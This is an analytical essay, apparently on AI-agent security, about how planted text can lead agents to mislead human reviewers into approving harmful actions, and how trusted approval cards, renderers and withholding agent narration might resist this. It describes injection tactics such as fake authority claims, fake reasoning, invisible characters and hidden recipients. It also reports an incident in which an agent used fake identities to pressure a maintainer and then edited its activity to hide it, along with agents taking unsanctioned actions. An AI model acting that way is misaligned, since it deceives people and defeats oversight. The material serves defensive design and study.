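The agent and the reviewer give less protection together if the same planted text tends to fool both. Suppose planted text gets past each of them one time in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, one attempt in 100 gets past both, but if the same texts fool both, as many as one in ten could.

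The agent's mistakes and the reviewer's may be related. Pandey and Bhujang conclude that direct orders no longer work against current models. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks "increasingly resemble social engineering", the manipulation of people through misplaced trust or false urgency. If training has taught agents to ignore crude attacks, the attacks that still work may also look plausible to a human reviewer.

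The evidence only partly supports the first part of this argument, that crude attacks have stopped working. Pandey and Bhujang's 0% figure is for one small model labelling log entries, and the same kind of instruction distorted up to 15% of that model's summaries under one of the defences. Crude instructions worked most of the time on NetInjectBench's small models. In the competition, attempts that openly told the agent to override its rules succeeded 3.4% of the time, the same rate as attempts that impersonated someone in authority. The typical attempt combined about four tactics, so these figures cannot isolate the effect of any one tactic. OpenAI bases its statement on its own experience and gives one example but no dataset.

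There is better evidence that plausible planted text works more often than crude text on the same model. NetInjectBench found this both with and without defences. In LogJack, GPT-4o never followed one obvious attack in five trials, but followed one disguised as a routine procedure every time.

But text that is plausible to a model may look strange to a person. The most successful tactic in the competition, succeeding 4.3% of the time, was to plant fake reasoning that the agent would mistake for its own. Fake formatting marks succeeded 4.0% of the time. Most people would probably find either one odd. Even OpenAI's example, which reads mostly like an ordinary email about a company restructuring, includes sentences about what the recipient's AI assistant is authorised to do. An employee who read the whole email might well wonder why they were there.

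The oddness of planted text protects the reviewer only if she sees the original. When the agent restates a claim or mistakes it for metadata, it can turn the strange text into an ordinary sentence about a supplier and a ticket, which could fool a reviewer who would not have been fooled by the original wording.

None of these experiments measured a human reviewer's decisions, so whether reviewers would approve such requests is still unknown. The claim in the firewall example would be a good one to test on people, because it needs no strange formatting and could pass for a colleague's note even if the engineer read the log entry herself.

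## How reviewers are persuaded to approve

Social engineering of a reviewer means influencing her judgement so that she approves a harmful action, without tampering with the approval step. The on-call engineer might approve the outsider's address because she believes something false, for example that it belongs to a supplier. She might defer to the agent and approve without weighing the claim. Or she might judge sensibly from a screen that leaves out the fact that would have made her refuse.

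A better screen can supply a missing fact, but it helps less with false belief and deference, because both can occur even when the screen shows everything correctly. A deceived reviewer needs better evidence, while one who defers may not have looked at good evidence that was already available.

### Why a false claim convinces

The claim that ticket 4411 approves the address relies on someone else's authority. If the engineer refuses, she is overruling a colleague as well as doubting an agent. In a large company, she cannot know everyone who is allowed to approve a supplier. Tony Garcia, a security chief interviewed in TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep*, thinks an unfamiliar name may be enough to get a request approved without scrutiny in such a company, though this is his opinion and he has no data.

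Software is poor at warning reviewers about claims of authority. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested Meta's injection detectors on 8,400 emails, comparing neutral messages with versions that differed by one clause claiming authority. The newer detector scored 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Mentioning an earlier approval also leads the engineer to ask whether she has a reason to reopen a settled matter, rather than whether the address should be allowed through, and in the middle of the night she probably has no such reason.

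Urgency makes checking harder to justify. The outage is real, so it is reasonable for the engineer to hurry. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies of how people use automated advice, with 19,774 participants in total. In one of them, Cao and colleagues found that people with less time to decide relied more on an AI's suggestion, although they were better at resisting it on spatial-reasoning problems.

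A fluent technical rationale is convincing partly because it explains the symptoms. If a supplier had changed its address, its connections would fail, and the engineer may already suspect a change like that. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, also covered in the review, found that people followed an algorithm's advice selectively, when it matched their stereotypes. A false explanation that fits the engineer's theory of the fault may therefore get less scrutiny than one that surprises her.

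The claim becomes more credible when the agent repeats it. The engineer would be suspicious of a stranger's email asking her to open the firewall, but this request comes from a tool her own company installed. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai et al., 2026) argues that delegating a task changes people's attitude, so that they ask whether the job is done instead of whether the message is safe. The engineer has some reason to trust the agent, which may have read logs correctly for months. But that record is evidence only of how well the agent reads logs, not of whether the people who can write to them are honest.

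### The maintainer who refused

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has documented an agent trying to manipulate a real human reviewer. AISI's *Incident Report* of August 2026 covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

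In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, where anyone can submit code but a maintainer decides what goes in. Nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone, but it researched the project's maintainers and used several fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When somebody challenged the submission in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

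The agent was an outsider that the maintainer was not supervising, and the case did not involve indirect prompt injection. It still shows that a current model can arrive at social engineering by itself, and that a reviewer can resist it. The maintainer probably had an easier task than the on-call engineer, because maintainers expect strangers to submit bad code, can read the code itself, and can usually let a submission wait. AISI does not explain what made this submission suspicious.

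One refusal is not enough to estimate how often reviewers would refuse. AISI adds that in several of the cases the margin was narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". It also warns against drawing strong conclusions from the agent's behaviour. A faulty prompt led the agents in some runs to believe they could not solve the task within its intended limits, and AISI cannot yet say how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

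### Models against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with unusually persuasive people in four preregistered experiments, which included 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. In the first experiment, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, then rated it again.

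The persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, who had helped choose the topics, had spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and the models moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters.

The models' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. The more checkable claims a persuader made, the further opinion moved, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Participants were also bad at telling when their partner had made things up.

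The effect extended to behaviour. In the last experiment, people who had talked to a model gave 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than people who had talked to a professional fundraiser.

Reviewing an approval request differs from what these participants did. They were mostly forming opinions on policy, where there is often no single fact to look up, and they were not responsible for a computer system. The researchers had told the models to persuade, whereas an incident agent may only be repeating what it read. Most approval requests are also a single message rather than a conversation.

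The findings matter most where the reviewer can question the agent before she decides. If the engineer asks the agent whether it is sure about the supplier, she may get a long, detailed and wrong answer, and the detail could make her more confident. Participants' opinions had mostly drifted back when Hackenburg and colleagues asked again five to ten months later. A later change of mind would not help the engineer, because the firewall change takes effect at once.

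### Following wrong advice

A reviewer who defers to the agent doesn't need to be persuaded. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated recommendation over one's own judgement, even when better information is available. Researchers usually measure it by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow it.

Wrong AI suggestions can greatly reduce even experienced reviewers' accuracy. In a trial by Dratsch and colleagues that Romeo and Conti describe, 27 radiologists read mammograms with an AI's suggested score. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

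Scepticism about AI advice does not reliably stop people from relying on it. Gaube and colleagues found that radiologists rated advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but still relied on it.

Two of the studies in Romeo and Conti's review, one by Selten and colleagues and one by Bashkirova and Krpan, found no automation bias. Both concluded that people mainly accept advice that confirms what they already think. The review included only studies that set out to examine automation bias or over-reliance, so it shows that the effect can occur but not how common it is in ordinary work.

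Some vendors replied to Checkmarx and Wiz that users are responsible for what they approve. Assigning responsibility this way may settle who is to blame, but a study by Kupfer and colleagues suggests that it doesn't make reviewers read more carefully. Participants used an AI dashboard to select job candidates. Warning them that the AI could make mistakes led them to check its recommendations more thoroughly, which improved their decisions. Stressing their responsibility for the outcome had no significant effect.

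### Explanations and over-reliance

One remedy, which AWS recommends, is to have the agent explain itself, but most of the experiments on explanations that Romeo and Conti collected are discouraging. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues gave radiologists heatmaps highlighting the areas behind an AI's reading of a mammogram. The heatmaps improved accuracy when the AI was right but encouraged over-diagnosis when it was wrong, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest. Nourani and colleagues found that explanations made people more confident without correcting the excessive trust that a good first impression had created.

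Changing the amount of explanation does not solve the problem either. Cecil and colleagues found that complex explanations overloaded people, while Jacobs and colleagues found that very simple ones left them especially vulnerable to wrong advice. *AI as Teammate or Tool?* (2026), a review of work from 2023 to 2025, also warns that more information can increase over-reliance.

Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI's answer, for instance by having them decide first and see the AI's suggestion afterwards. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but participants liked and trusted them less. A company that chooses its approval screen by user satisfaction could therefore easily pick the worse one.

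Explanations seem to help when they make an answer easier to check. Planted text can remove this benefit, because the agent's explanation may be based on text the attacker wrote. If the engineer checks the agent's reasoning against the log, the log will support it. She would learn more from a link to ticket 4411 in the ticketing system.

### People supervising agents

Few experiments have put people in charge of an agent that has read planted text. Li and colleagues ran the largest, with 303 people recruited online. Each completed three tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email, with an agent that the researchers had manipulated through its reading material, memory or tools. The researchers presented these as ordinary work tasks to avoid putting participants on guard, and afterwards asked them whether anything had seemed unusual.

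Among participants who saw only a disclaimer at the start, 8.6% answered yes or said they were unsure. The figure was 20.0% with a reminder beside every response, and 25.0% with an alert that interrupted the work when the agent's output looked suspicious. Only 2.7% of participants correctly identified the attack.

These figures measure how many people noticed an attack, and a person can refuse a bad request without noticing one. The comparison between warnings is also uncertain, because the paper gives group sizes of roughly 100 each in one place and 183, 60 and 60 in another. Li and colleagues report an "Expert's Paradox", in which technical professionals were less likely than other users to notice an attack, but with the basic disclaimer the rates were 6.8% and 9.6%, a difference that could easily be chance. The medical trials, which were designed to compare levels of experience, mostly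 found that expertise helps. The low overall rate of noticing is less open to doubt.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 unpaid volunteers to decide whether to approve 12 agent requests each, six of them harmful. In one scenario, a user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, but a planted note leads the agent to put the raw invoices into the file it proposes to send. Four groups of 20 volunteers saw different amounts of information.

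| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

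Much of the improvement came from supplying missing facts. But volunteers who saw the full log had every relevant fact and still approved about a third of the harmful requests. They must have misread the log, believed the wrong thing or not looked closely, and the experiment does not show which. The benefit of spelling out the combined effect is uncertain, since the adjusted estimate ranges from about 20 points better to 4 points worse.

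Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the user's request, although nobody had attacked the agent. Participants who had to approve or reject each action let through 40.3% of the excessive ones and 94.1% of the necessary ones, so they were not simply approving everything.

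Some of these approvals may reflect what people wanted. Most people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which would do little harm. But about a third let it read private messages, and a similar share let it permanently delete an old timesheet.

In another group, a model approved routine actions automatically and referred ten to the user, including all seven excessive ones. Users approved the excessive actions 46.1% of the time, so seeing only the doubtful cases does not seem to have made them more careful. This matters for companies that escalate only risky actions and expect reviewers to treat each request as a warning. Yan worked alone and without a formal ethics review, and the study needs repeating.

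Supervising an agent can also improve people's decisions. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants completed eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing OpenAI's Operator, on websites designed to manipulate users. Hossain and colleagues report that oversight helped people avoid the manipulation, but it also narrowed their attention and added mental effort.

None of these experiments varied authority, urgency or prior approval separately, so it is still unclear how much each one makes a request like the engineer's more persuasive. The experiments also did not observe professionals approving actions on systems they run.

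### Reviewers who caught the attack

Reviewers do catch attacks. With the most informative screen, Hossain's volunteers refused three quarters of the harmful requests, taking about half a minute on each. *VerificAgent* (Nguyen, Desai and colleagues, 2025) reports a better result for a different kind of review. Its agent learns to use office software and stores the lessons in its memory. Before deployment, people check those lessons, remove the bad ones and freeze the rest. In a test with 60 adversarial entries, 13 passed the automated checks, and the human reviewers removed all 13.

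Thirteen entries is a small sample, and a reviewer who missed one in ten would still have about a 25% chance of catching them all. The conditions also favoured the reviewers. In VerificAgent's design, experts check a fixed list of statements about familiar software specifically to find errors, with AI suggestions to help them. They can finish before the agent is deployed, so they don't have to decide during an outage.

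Reviewers who expect trouble tend to be more careful. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) cites earlier research in which asking people about privacy at the start of a study made them more cautious throughout. In Hossain's experiment, half of all requests were harmful, so a volunteer could quickly learn that refusing was often right. But the on-call engineer may approve hundreds of legitimate requests before she meets a planted one, and by then approval fatigue will probably have made her less attentive.

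An engineer might also do better than Li's participants, who were online workers with little to lose if the wrong imaginary candidate got the job. She knows her own network, and she has a stronger reason to look closely because she would have to clean up after a break-in. The existing studies do not show which of these differences matters more, so neither 8.6% nor 13 out of 13 is a good forecast of how she would do.

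### What training can change

The most encouraging evidence is for training in the subject itself. In a study of 210 nurses and physicians by Kücking and colleagues, covered by Romeo and Conti, those with specific training in wound care were less likely to accept an AI's wrong assessment of a wound. Dikmen and Burns found a similar effect from giving non-experts relevant background knowledge.

Teaching reviewers about AI in general is less dependable. Horowitz and Kahn found that people with moderate knowledge of AI over-relied on it most, while those with extensive knowledge relied on it in the most balanced way. Kupfer's participants checked more after a warning about AI errors. In the heatmap experiment, however, giving radiologists favourable or unfavourable information about AI beforehand made no significant difference.

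Letting people experience a harmless attack may make the danger more vivid. Li and colleagues propose using their simulated tasks for this, and report that over 90% of participants who recognised the risk said they would be more careful in future. That intention may not change their behaviour. Before the experiment, 75.9% of participants had said they often checked an AI's work, yet very few of them noticed anything wrong.

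In training, the engineer can learn to open any ticket the agent cites and where to look up which colleagues may approve a supplier. She can also learn that she may leave a supplier disconnected until morning if she cannot confirm the request. She is more likely to follow that advice if opening the ticket takes seconds and her manager does not reproach her for the delay. Even after training, she will not know who owns a given network address unless she can look it up, and she will not be equally alert throughout every shift.

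## Showing the reviewer the real action instead of the agent's description

An engineer who reads every request carefully can still be misled if the agent wrote the description. One remedy is to have trusted code build the approval screen from the action itself, an idea that comes from older work on digital signatures.

### What you see is what you sign

A digital signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed a particular file and that nobody has changed the file since, but it does not prove what the signer saw on her screen. "What you see is what you sign", a principle from the late 1990s, requires the signed file to match what the signer saw.

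An agent's description of an action can easily differ from the action itself. *Digital Signatures and Electronic Documents* (Kain, Smith and Asokan, 2002) describes an expense form that shows modest figures to the manager who signs it and larger ones to the office that pays. The file stays the same, so the signature remains valid. The researchers made Word, Excel, PDF and formatted email documents whose visible contents depended on factors such as the date or the reader's software, and several signing products accepted them. Their findings stopped their own university from introducing a signing system with this flaw. They considered a document format whose contents cannot change as one remedy, but wondered whether users would accept it.

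Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues object in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS* that nobody can satisfy the principle literally, because a signer never sees the bits she signs, only one possible representation of them. In practice, the important questions are which program produces that representation and who could have tampered with it. In *Robust WYSIWYS*, Josang and Alfayyadh (2008) considered ordinary computers untrustworthy because it is extremely hard to establish that nobody has tampered with one. They warned that a compromised computer could make people liable for documents they never meant to sign, much as a deceived engineer can be blamed because of an approval log. Their method worked directly only for ASCII text (unaccented letters, digits and basic punctuation), and anything more elaborate needed a specially defined layout language.

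The usual solution is a trusted path, a channel between trusted code and a person in which other software cannot change what the person sees or respond for them. In some hardware wallets, which are small devices for authorising cryptocurrency payments, for example, a protected chip sends the payment details straight to the device's own screen, so malware on the attached computer cannot change them on the way.

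### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025 thieves stole cryptocurrency worth about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea. No AI agent was involved, but the theft shows how much a false display can cost. Bybit kept the money in a wallet that required approval from at least three people. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains that the attackers had altered the web page on which the signers reviewed transactions, so a transaction that looked like a routine internal transfer gave the attackers control of the wallet.

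Requiring three signers did not help. All three signatures were genuine, but the signers had relied on the same web page. An additional reviewer protects against a false display only if she sees the request through a different system.

The signers' hardware wallets had their own screens, which could have exposed the deception, but such wallets do not show the full meaning of what the user is signing, according to *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits. Rivas and colleagues, who do not know which wallets the signers used, reconstructed how the genuine and false transactions would have looked on a wallet screen. The two differed slightly, in data that people cannot readily interpret. The most important difference was in the field giving the type of operation. Even a signer who noticed it might have accepted it, because Bybit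 had made a legitimate transaction of the same type that January.

A trusted path is of little use if the reviewer cannot understand what it shows. Rivas and colleagues suggest that Bybit used a more complex wallet than it needed. A simpler wallet, limited to the kinds of transfer the company made, could have shown each transfer in readable form.

### Consent Integrity

Weng adapts the signature principle to AI agents under the name Consent Integrity, or "what you approve is what executes". A system has this property if it meets four conditions for every consequential action:

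1. A trusted program outside the agent builds the description that the reviewer sees, and builds it from the action itself, ignoring the agent's narration.
2. The description includes every fact about the action that matters for security, even if the agent has disguised it.
3. The reviewer reads the description and answers it over a trusted path.
4. Nothing runs under the approval except the action described.

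The program in the first condition is a trusted renderer, and the fourth condition is called binding. For the second condition, Weng lists the facts that matter: whether the action sends data over the network and where to, runs code fetched from the network, reads passwords or keys, destroys something irreversibly, gains extra privileges, or writes outside the project's folder.

In older signing systems such as hardware wallets, the wallet's own chip produces the description, even if an attacker controls the computer. An agent's description is less secure because planted text can influence it, so the attacker may control the component that writes it. Asking the agent for a better explanation therefore cannot satisfy the first condition. The renderer has to observe the action from outside the agent, just before it takes effect.

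The other difference is that an agent's action reaches the computer as a low-level event, such as starting a program or opening a network connection. The event may be encoded or refer to a script whose contents don't appear in the command. Someone has to translate it into terms a person can judge, and the agent may be trying to prevent this. Weng contrasts this with a wallet, where the transaction becomes meaningful "after light decoding". The Bybit case suggests that Weng understates how hard wallet transactions are to interpret, and that the difference is one of degree.

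No program can decode every possible action, so no real system can fully meet the second condition. Weng's weaker target is for the renderer to report every relevant fact it can establish and put an uninspectable or high-risk label on anything it cannot classify. This is meant to prevent a "silent approval bypass", in which a dangerous action runs without the renderer reporting the danger or applying either label.

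### From tool call to approval card

A trusted renderer first intercepts the agent's tool call. This protects the company only if the agent has no other way to act, so shell commands, network connections, file changes and tool calls must all pass through the renderer. Operating system sandboxing can enforce this. Weng's prototype is designed on the assumption that the agent cannot bypass the renderer.

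The renderer then puts the call into a standard form, so that one action cannot appear in several forms. Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway that does this by writing out file paths in full and converting email addresses to lower case. If the gateway itself carries out the action, it also follows symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. This addresses the problem Wiz reported, in which the dialog named one file and the edit changed another. Each tool has a fixed list of arguments (the values the agent passes to it) with a declared type for each, and the gateway rejects a call that contains any other argument.

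Next, the renderer works out what the action would do. This is simple for a tool that adds one address to a firewall's allow-list, but harder for a shell command. Weng's prototype strips out padding, undoes layers of encoding and looks for the facts on its list. If the command runs a script, the prototype reads the script too, because the file name can look harmless whatever the script contains. In one of Weng's examples, the agent claims to be applying recommended editor settings, but the renderer's description states that the command runs code fetched from the network.

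The prototype also tracks where files came from. If the agent wrote a script earlier in the session and the prototype classified it as harmless, the agent can run it without another prompt. If a file's contents came from the network, running it counts as running code from the network. These are rules of thumb. For example, the prototype trusts a program that the agent built locally, even though the build may have included outside components.

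The renderer marks anything it cannot analyse, such as a compiled program of unknown origin, as uninspectable. It then builds the approval screen, which shows the agent's description only as text labelled untrusted. In Weng's design, a person sees the request only if the renderer found a danger or could not inspect the action.

### Rules for the card

A renderer outside the agent can still produce a misleading screen, because the agent chooses the values in the call and the screen has to display them. Kodathala and colleagues therefore give rules for what they call the approval card.

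Every value on the card appears in quotation marks with its type beside it, and no two different actions may produce the same card. The researchers had found different actions that looked the same in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. Its form for asking users questions displayed identical requests for a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another. The standard already tells developers to use a different method for sensitive requests, so the finding mainly shows what can happen when a renderer passes on free text.

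The card's text also needs sanitising character by character. An attacker can hide the important part of a value with invisible characters that take up space, or with characters that change the order in which the surrounding text appears. The gateway replaces any character outside an approved list with a visible code and adds a warning. It also replaces a long run of blanks with a marker giving their number, and shortens long values, with a button to show the rest. Of the ten agent frameworks the researchers audited, only OpenClaw, an open-source agent, ships a card that escapes invisible characters and limits length.

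Sanitising is less effective against characters that look alike. The gateway converts email domains to plain ASCII, which makes a letter borrowed from another alphabet obvious. But legitimate domains in that alphabet look just as odd after conversion, and the conversion doesn't reveal a digit 1 used in place of a lower-case L.

The card's title lists every target, meaning every recipient, account, web address and file path, so an agent cannot hide an extra recipient among the details. The card also flags new recipients and commands that contain program code. Argument names chosen by the agent appear in a separate section, each with a fixed prefix, because an agent could otherwise name an argument "Target" and make it look like one of the card's own labels. The agent's explanation comes last, collapsed by default, under a warning that it may be false.

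A familiar name can also mislead reviewers. A sample card in Google's Agent Payments Protocol shows the payee's name, which the merchant chooses, but the approval applies to the payee's identifier. Two different payees can therefore look the same. A card should always show the value the system will act on, even if a name would be easier to read.

### The card for the firewall request

Under these rules, the on-call engineer might receive the following card:

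| Part of the card | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Title | ADD TO FIREWALL ALLOW-LIST: "203.0.113.24" |
| Risk note | First request involving this address |
| Effect | Traffic from "203.0.113.24" will pass the firewall |
| Arguments (names chosen by the agent, values exactly as the firewall will receive them) | arg.address: "203.0.113.24" [type: network address]<br>arg.comment: "Supplier, see ticket 4411" [type: text] |
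| Requested by | Incident agent, during tonight's outage |
| Agent's explanation (UNTRUSTED, may be false; collapsed) | "This address belongs to a supplier. Ticket 4411 approves it." |

This is much better than a paragraph written by the agent. The engineer can see at once that she is opening the firewall to a single address and the company has not handled a request for it before. If the agent had asked for a range of addresses while describing a single one, the title would show the range.

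The comment is a weak point. Suppose the firewall tool lets whoever adds an address attach a comment for later reference. The comment is part of the change, so an accurate card has to show it, and it appears outside the box for untrusted text. The quotation marks and the word "text" indicate that somebody supplied it, but a tired reviewer could easily mistake it for the company's own record. The company could avoid this by removing the comment field from the tool, or by having the tool write a standard comment with the time and the approver's name.

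### Decoding shell commands

The firewall tool is easy to describe because it does only one thing. Weng tested the harder case, shell commands, on two public collections that other people had compiled.

GTFOBins catalogues ways to misuse ordinary programs on Unix-like systems. Weng turned its entries into 1,330 abusive commands. The prototype flagged 90.0% of them and passed the rest without warning. It identified a specific danger in only 405 commands and marked another 792 as uninspectable, so a reviewer would have learned what was wrong with fewer than a third of the 1,330.

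The second collection, tldr-pages, contains 28,798 examples of normal use. The prototype marked 87.0% of them uninspectable and let only 4.1% through without a prompt. It gave the same "uninspectable" label to about 60% of the abusive commands, so seeing the label would hardly help a reviewer decide whether to refuse. The comparison is rough because the ordinary commands come from a much wider range of programs, many of them probably obscure.

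Both error rates depend on the prototype's trust list of programs whose commands may run without a prompt if the analysis finds nothing dangerous. The prototype treats any program missing from the list as uninspectable, and this rule alone accounts for 83.4% of the ordinary commands. Every silent pass involved a program on the list. Adding a program therefore spares the reviewer many pointless prompts but gives an attacker another program to misuse unnoticed. Weng concludes that a renderer that only examines commands as they are about to run can choose between these errors but cannot avoid both.

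Neither rate is a good forecast for a working product. Of the 133 silent passes, 85 only wrote to temporary folders and eight were basic operations such as creating a folder. Weng counts 21 as misses by the analysis, but a real attacker would look for those gaps. The 87.0% probably overstates how often a programmer would see the label, because a catalogue gives a rarely used program as much weight as one used every hour.

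The prototype did much better on Weng's own test set, where it explained or flagged all 22 attacks. Weng warns against relying on that result because the test set and the prototype have the same author. An earlier version had also let no attacks through on its own tests, yet it missed common abuses. Adding some missing checks later reduced silent passes on GTFOBins from 15.0% to 10.0%, and Weng expects such repairs to continue indefinitely.

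The trade-off is worst for agents that can run any command, as many coding agents can. A company can avoid much of it by giving its agent narrow tools with a few typed arguments, which is close to what Rivas and colleagues recommend for wallets. But the agent can then do less. For example, an incident agent without a general shell will sometimes find a fault that it has no tool to repair.

### Simulated approvers

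Kodathala and colleagues tested whether a trusted card leads to better decisions. They used 609 pairs of a user task and an attack from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. In each case, the agent claimed to be doing what the user had asked while it requested something else, and a simulated approver compared what it saw with the user's task. The attacks succeeded 54% of the time when the agent wrote the card and 3% of the time with the trusted card. The attacks that got past the trusted card all used actions that the policy allowed without approval, such as fetching a web page.

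The simulated approver never overlooked anything, so 3% is a best case. A second simulated approver believed the agent's words whenever they were on the screen, and 54% of attacks succeeded against it with or without the trusted card. The card helped that approver only when the agent's explanation was removed from it.

Leaving out parts of the action can also let more attacks succeed. The researchers tested a card that showed only the payee and the amount, as older banking devices do. In this test, the agent described its actions truthfully, and a third simulated approver missed some details at rates the researchers had assumed. Attacks succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 6% for the full card, because the short card left out details such as an email's text or an extra recipient.

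These experiments reveal little about the trusted path, because the simulated attacker never tampered with the computer's display. When the researchers displayed the same card on the agent's own computer instead of a phone, the results were identical in all the AgentDojo tests and in 137 of 140 other comparisons. Even with a phone, the engineer has to trust the gateway's web page to show her the right card, because the phone's passkey signs a code tied to the action but does not display the action. The formal proofs assume that the page shows the right card, and when the researchers dropped this assumption, the proof software found an attack.

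### Language models as approvers

Some products already let a language model approve or reject actions in place of a person. Kodathala and colleagues gave 15 recent models from nine vendors the user's original request, followed by either the agent's narration or the trusted card. The test included 23 harmful actions and 11 harmless ones that might look suspicious.

The models refused 30% of the harmful actions when they saw only the narration and 98% when they saw the card. Every model improved with the card, and the weakest refused 90%. In one test, the user had asked the agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent added a hidden copy to an outsider. All 15 models approved the request when they saw only the narration and refused it when they saw the card. The narration did not mention the outsider, so the difference reflects missing information more than poor judgement.

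The models also refused 16% of the harmless actions when shown the card, but none when shown the narration. Most of these refusals came from a flaw in the test materials. The researchers had used placeholder text to avoid including real message or report bodies, and the models objected to it in 88 of the 103 refusals. Without those, the models would have refused about 2%. A company could have a milder version of this problem, because a more detailed card also contains more harmless details that look wrong.

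The models did worst when the agent replaced a value with a plausible alternative, such as an account number with two digits swapped. They caught 88% of those cases from the card.

Neither Weng nor Kodathala and colleagues tested people. On average, Hossain's volunteers refused more harmful requests when they saw the exact action, but they improved far less than the models did. The screens followed different rules, so the two results are not directly comparable, but a person may also skip lines on a card that a model would always read.

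### An accurate card for an unknown address

All of these approvers could compare the card with the user's own request. The on-call engineer has no request for 203.0.113.24 to compare it with, because the agent proposed that address after reading the logs.

The engineer cannot decide from the warnings on the card either. The address is new to the company, but so is the address of any supplier that has just moved its systems. The agent's explanation is labelled as possibly false, but a true explanation would carry the same label. If she opens the explanation anyway, she will find the outsider's claim about the supplier and the ticket, and the comment field repeats that claim.

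Nothing in the tool call establishes who owns the address, so better decoding would not help the reviewer. The renderer could print the owner's name beside the address only if it had a reliable record of who owns it. Without one, the card would look the same whether or not the address belonged to the supplier.

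## Deciding what context to withhold from the reviewer

An accurate approval card can still include the attacker's argument. In the firewall example, the agent's explanation repeats the claim that the address belongs to a supplier, and the request may also include the log entry that the claim came from. If the company left this text off the screen, the outsider would have less chance to persuade the engineer, but the engineer might lose information she needs to make a good decision.

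### The argument for withholding

The argument for leaving untrusted text off the screen has three premises:

1. Text that misled the agent can also mislead the reviewer.
2. The reviewer can judge the action without that text.
3. Facts from trusted sources can replace any useful information the text contained.

If all of these are true, showing the text can only do harm. They are probably true when a programmer has told an agent to email a report to her manager, because nothing on the web pages the agent read would help her judge whether the recipient is correct.

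The second premise is doubtful for the on-call engineer, because the text in the log is the only reason anyone has given for letting the address through.

A company that is willing to withhold only the outsider's original text or the agent's restatement of it should usually withhold the restatement, because the original may look odd to the reviewer in a way that the restatement does not.

### Cards with and without the agent's explanation

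Kodathala and colleagues also tested their card without the agent's explanation. Removing the explanation cut the attacks' success rate from 54% to 5% (95% confidence interval 1 to 13%) against the simulated approver that trusted the agent's words.

This result partly follows from the experiment's design. The researchers programmed the approver to trust the explanation, so without one it could only compare the card with the user's task. The experiment shows how much a completely credulous reviewer would gain from not seeing the explanation, but not how many reviewers are credulous.

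Removing the explanation had little effect on the 15 language models that the researchers also tested. It changed at most two of 34 decisions for any model, probably because the models already refused nearly every harmful action on the card. It may have made them slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests. The models refused an average of about 16% of these requests with the explanation and 19% without it, but the change was not statistically significant for any model. Placeholder text in the test materials probably inflated both figures.

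A human reviewer is probably less credulous than that simulated approver and less thorough than the models. In these tests, removing the explanation protected the credulous approver a great deal and did little harm to the careful ones' decisions, which is a good reason to remove it. But every approver could compare the card with the user's own request, so the tests did not cover cases where a reviewer needs the explanation to judge the action.

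### Amazon's objection

That assumption is the weakest part of the argument. AWS says review becomes a formality unless the reviewer sees the agent's reasoning, the data sources and the possible consequences. If she has nothing to check and most requests are legitimate, she will soon learn to approve them all.

In a study by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers approved more harmful requests when they saw only a short description than when they had the full facts. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, adds that a reviewer can appear ineffective because the interface hid the evidence she needed. A company might then blame her, or decide that human review does not work, when the fault was in its interface.

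But the reasoning is the only item on AWS's list that has to come from the agent. Trusted code can work out many of an action's consequences, and it can list the logs and documents the agent read without reproducing their contents. A company can therefore follow most of AWS's advice and still withhold the agent's narration.

AWS's own guidance also gives a reason to distrust the reasoning it wants the reviewer to read. It says a model shouldn't decide how risky a request is, because untrusted content can influence the model, but that content could just as easily shape the reasoning. AWS also says the file should highlight the key factors instead of showing the reviewer raw logs, but it doesn't say who should choose the highlights. If the agent chooses them, an attacker may be able to influence what the reviewer looks at first.

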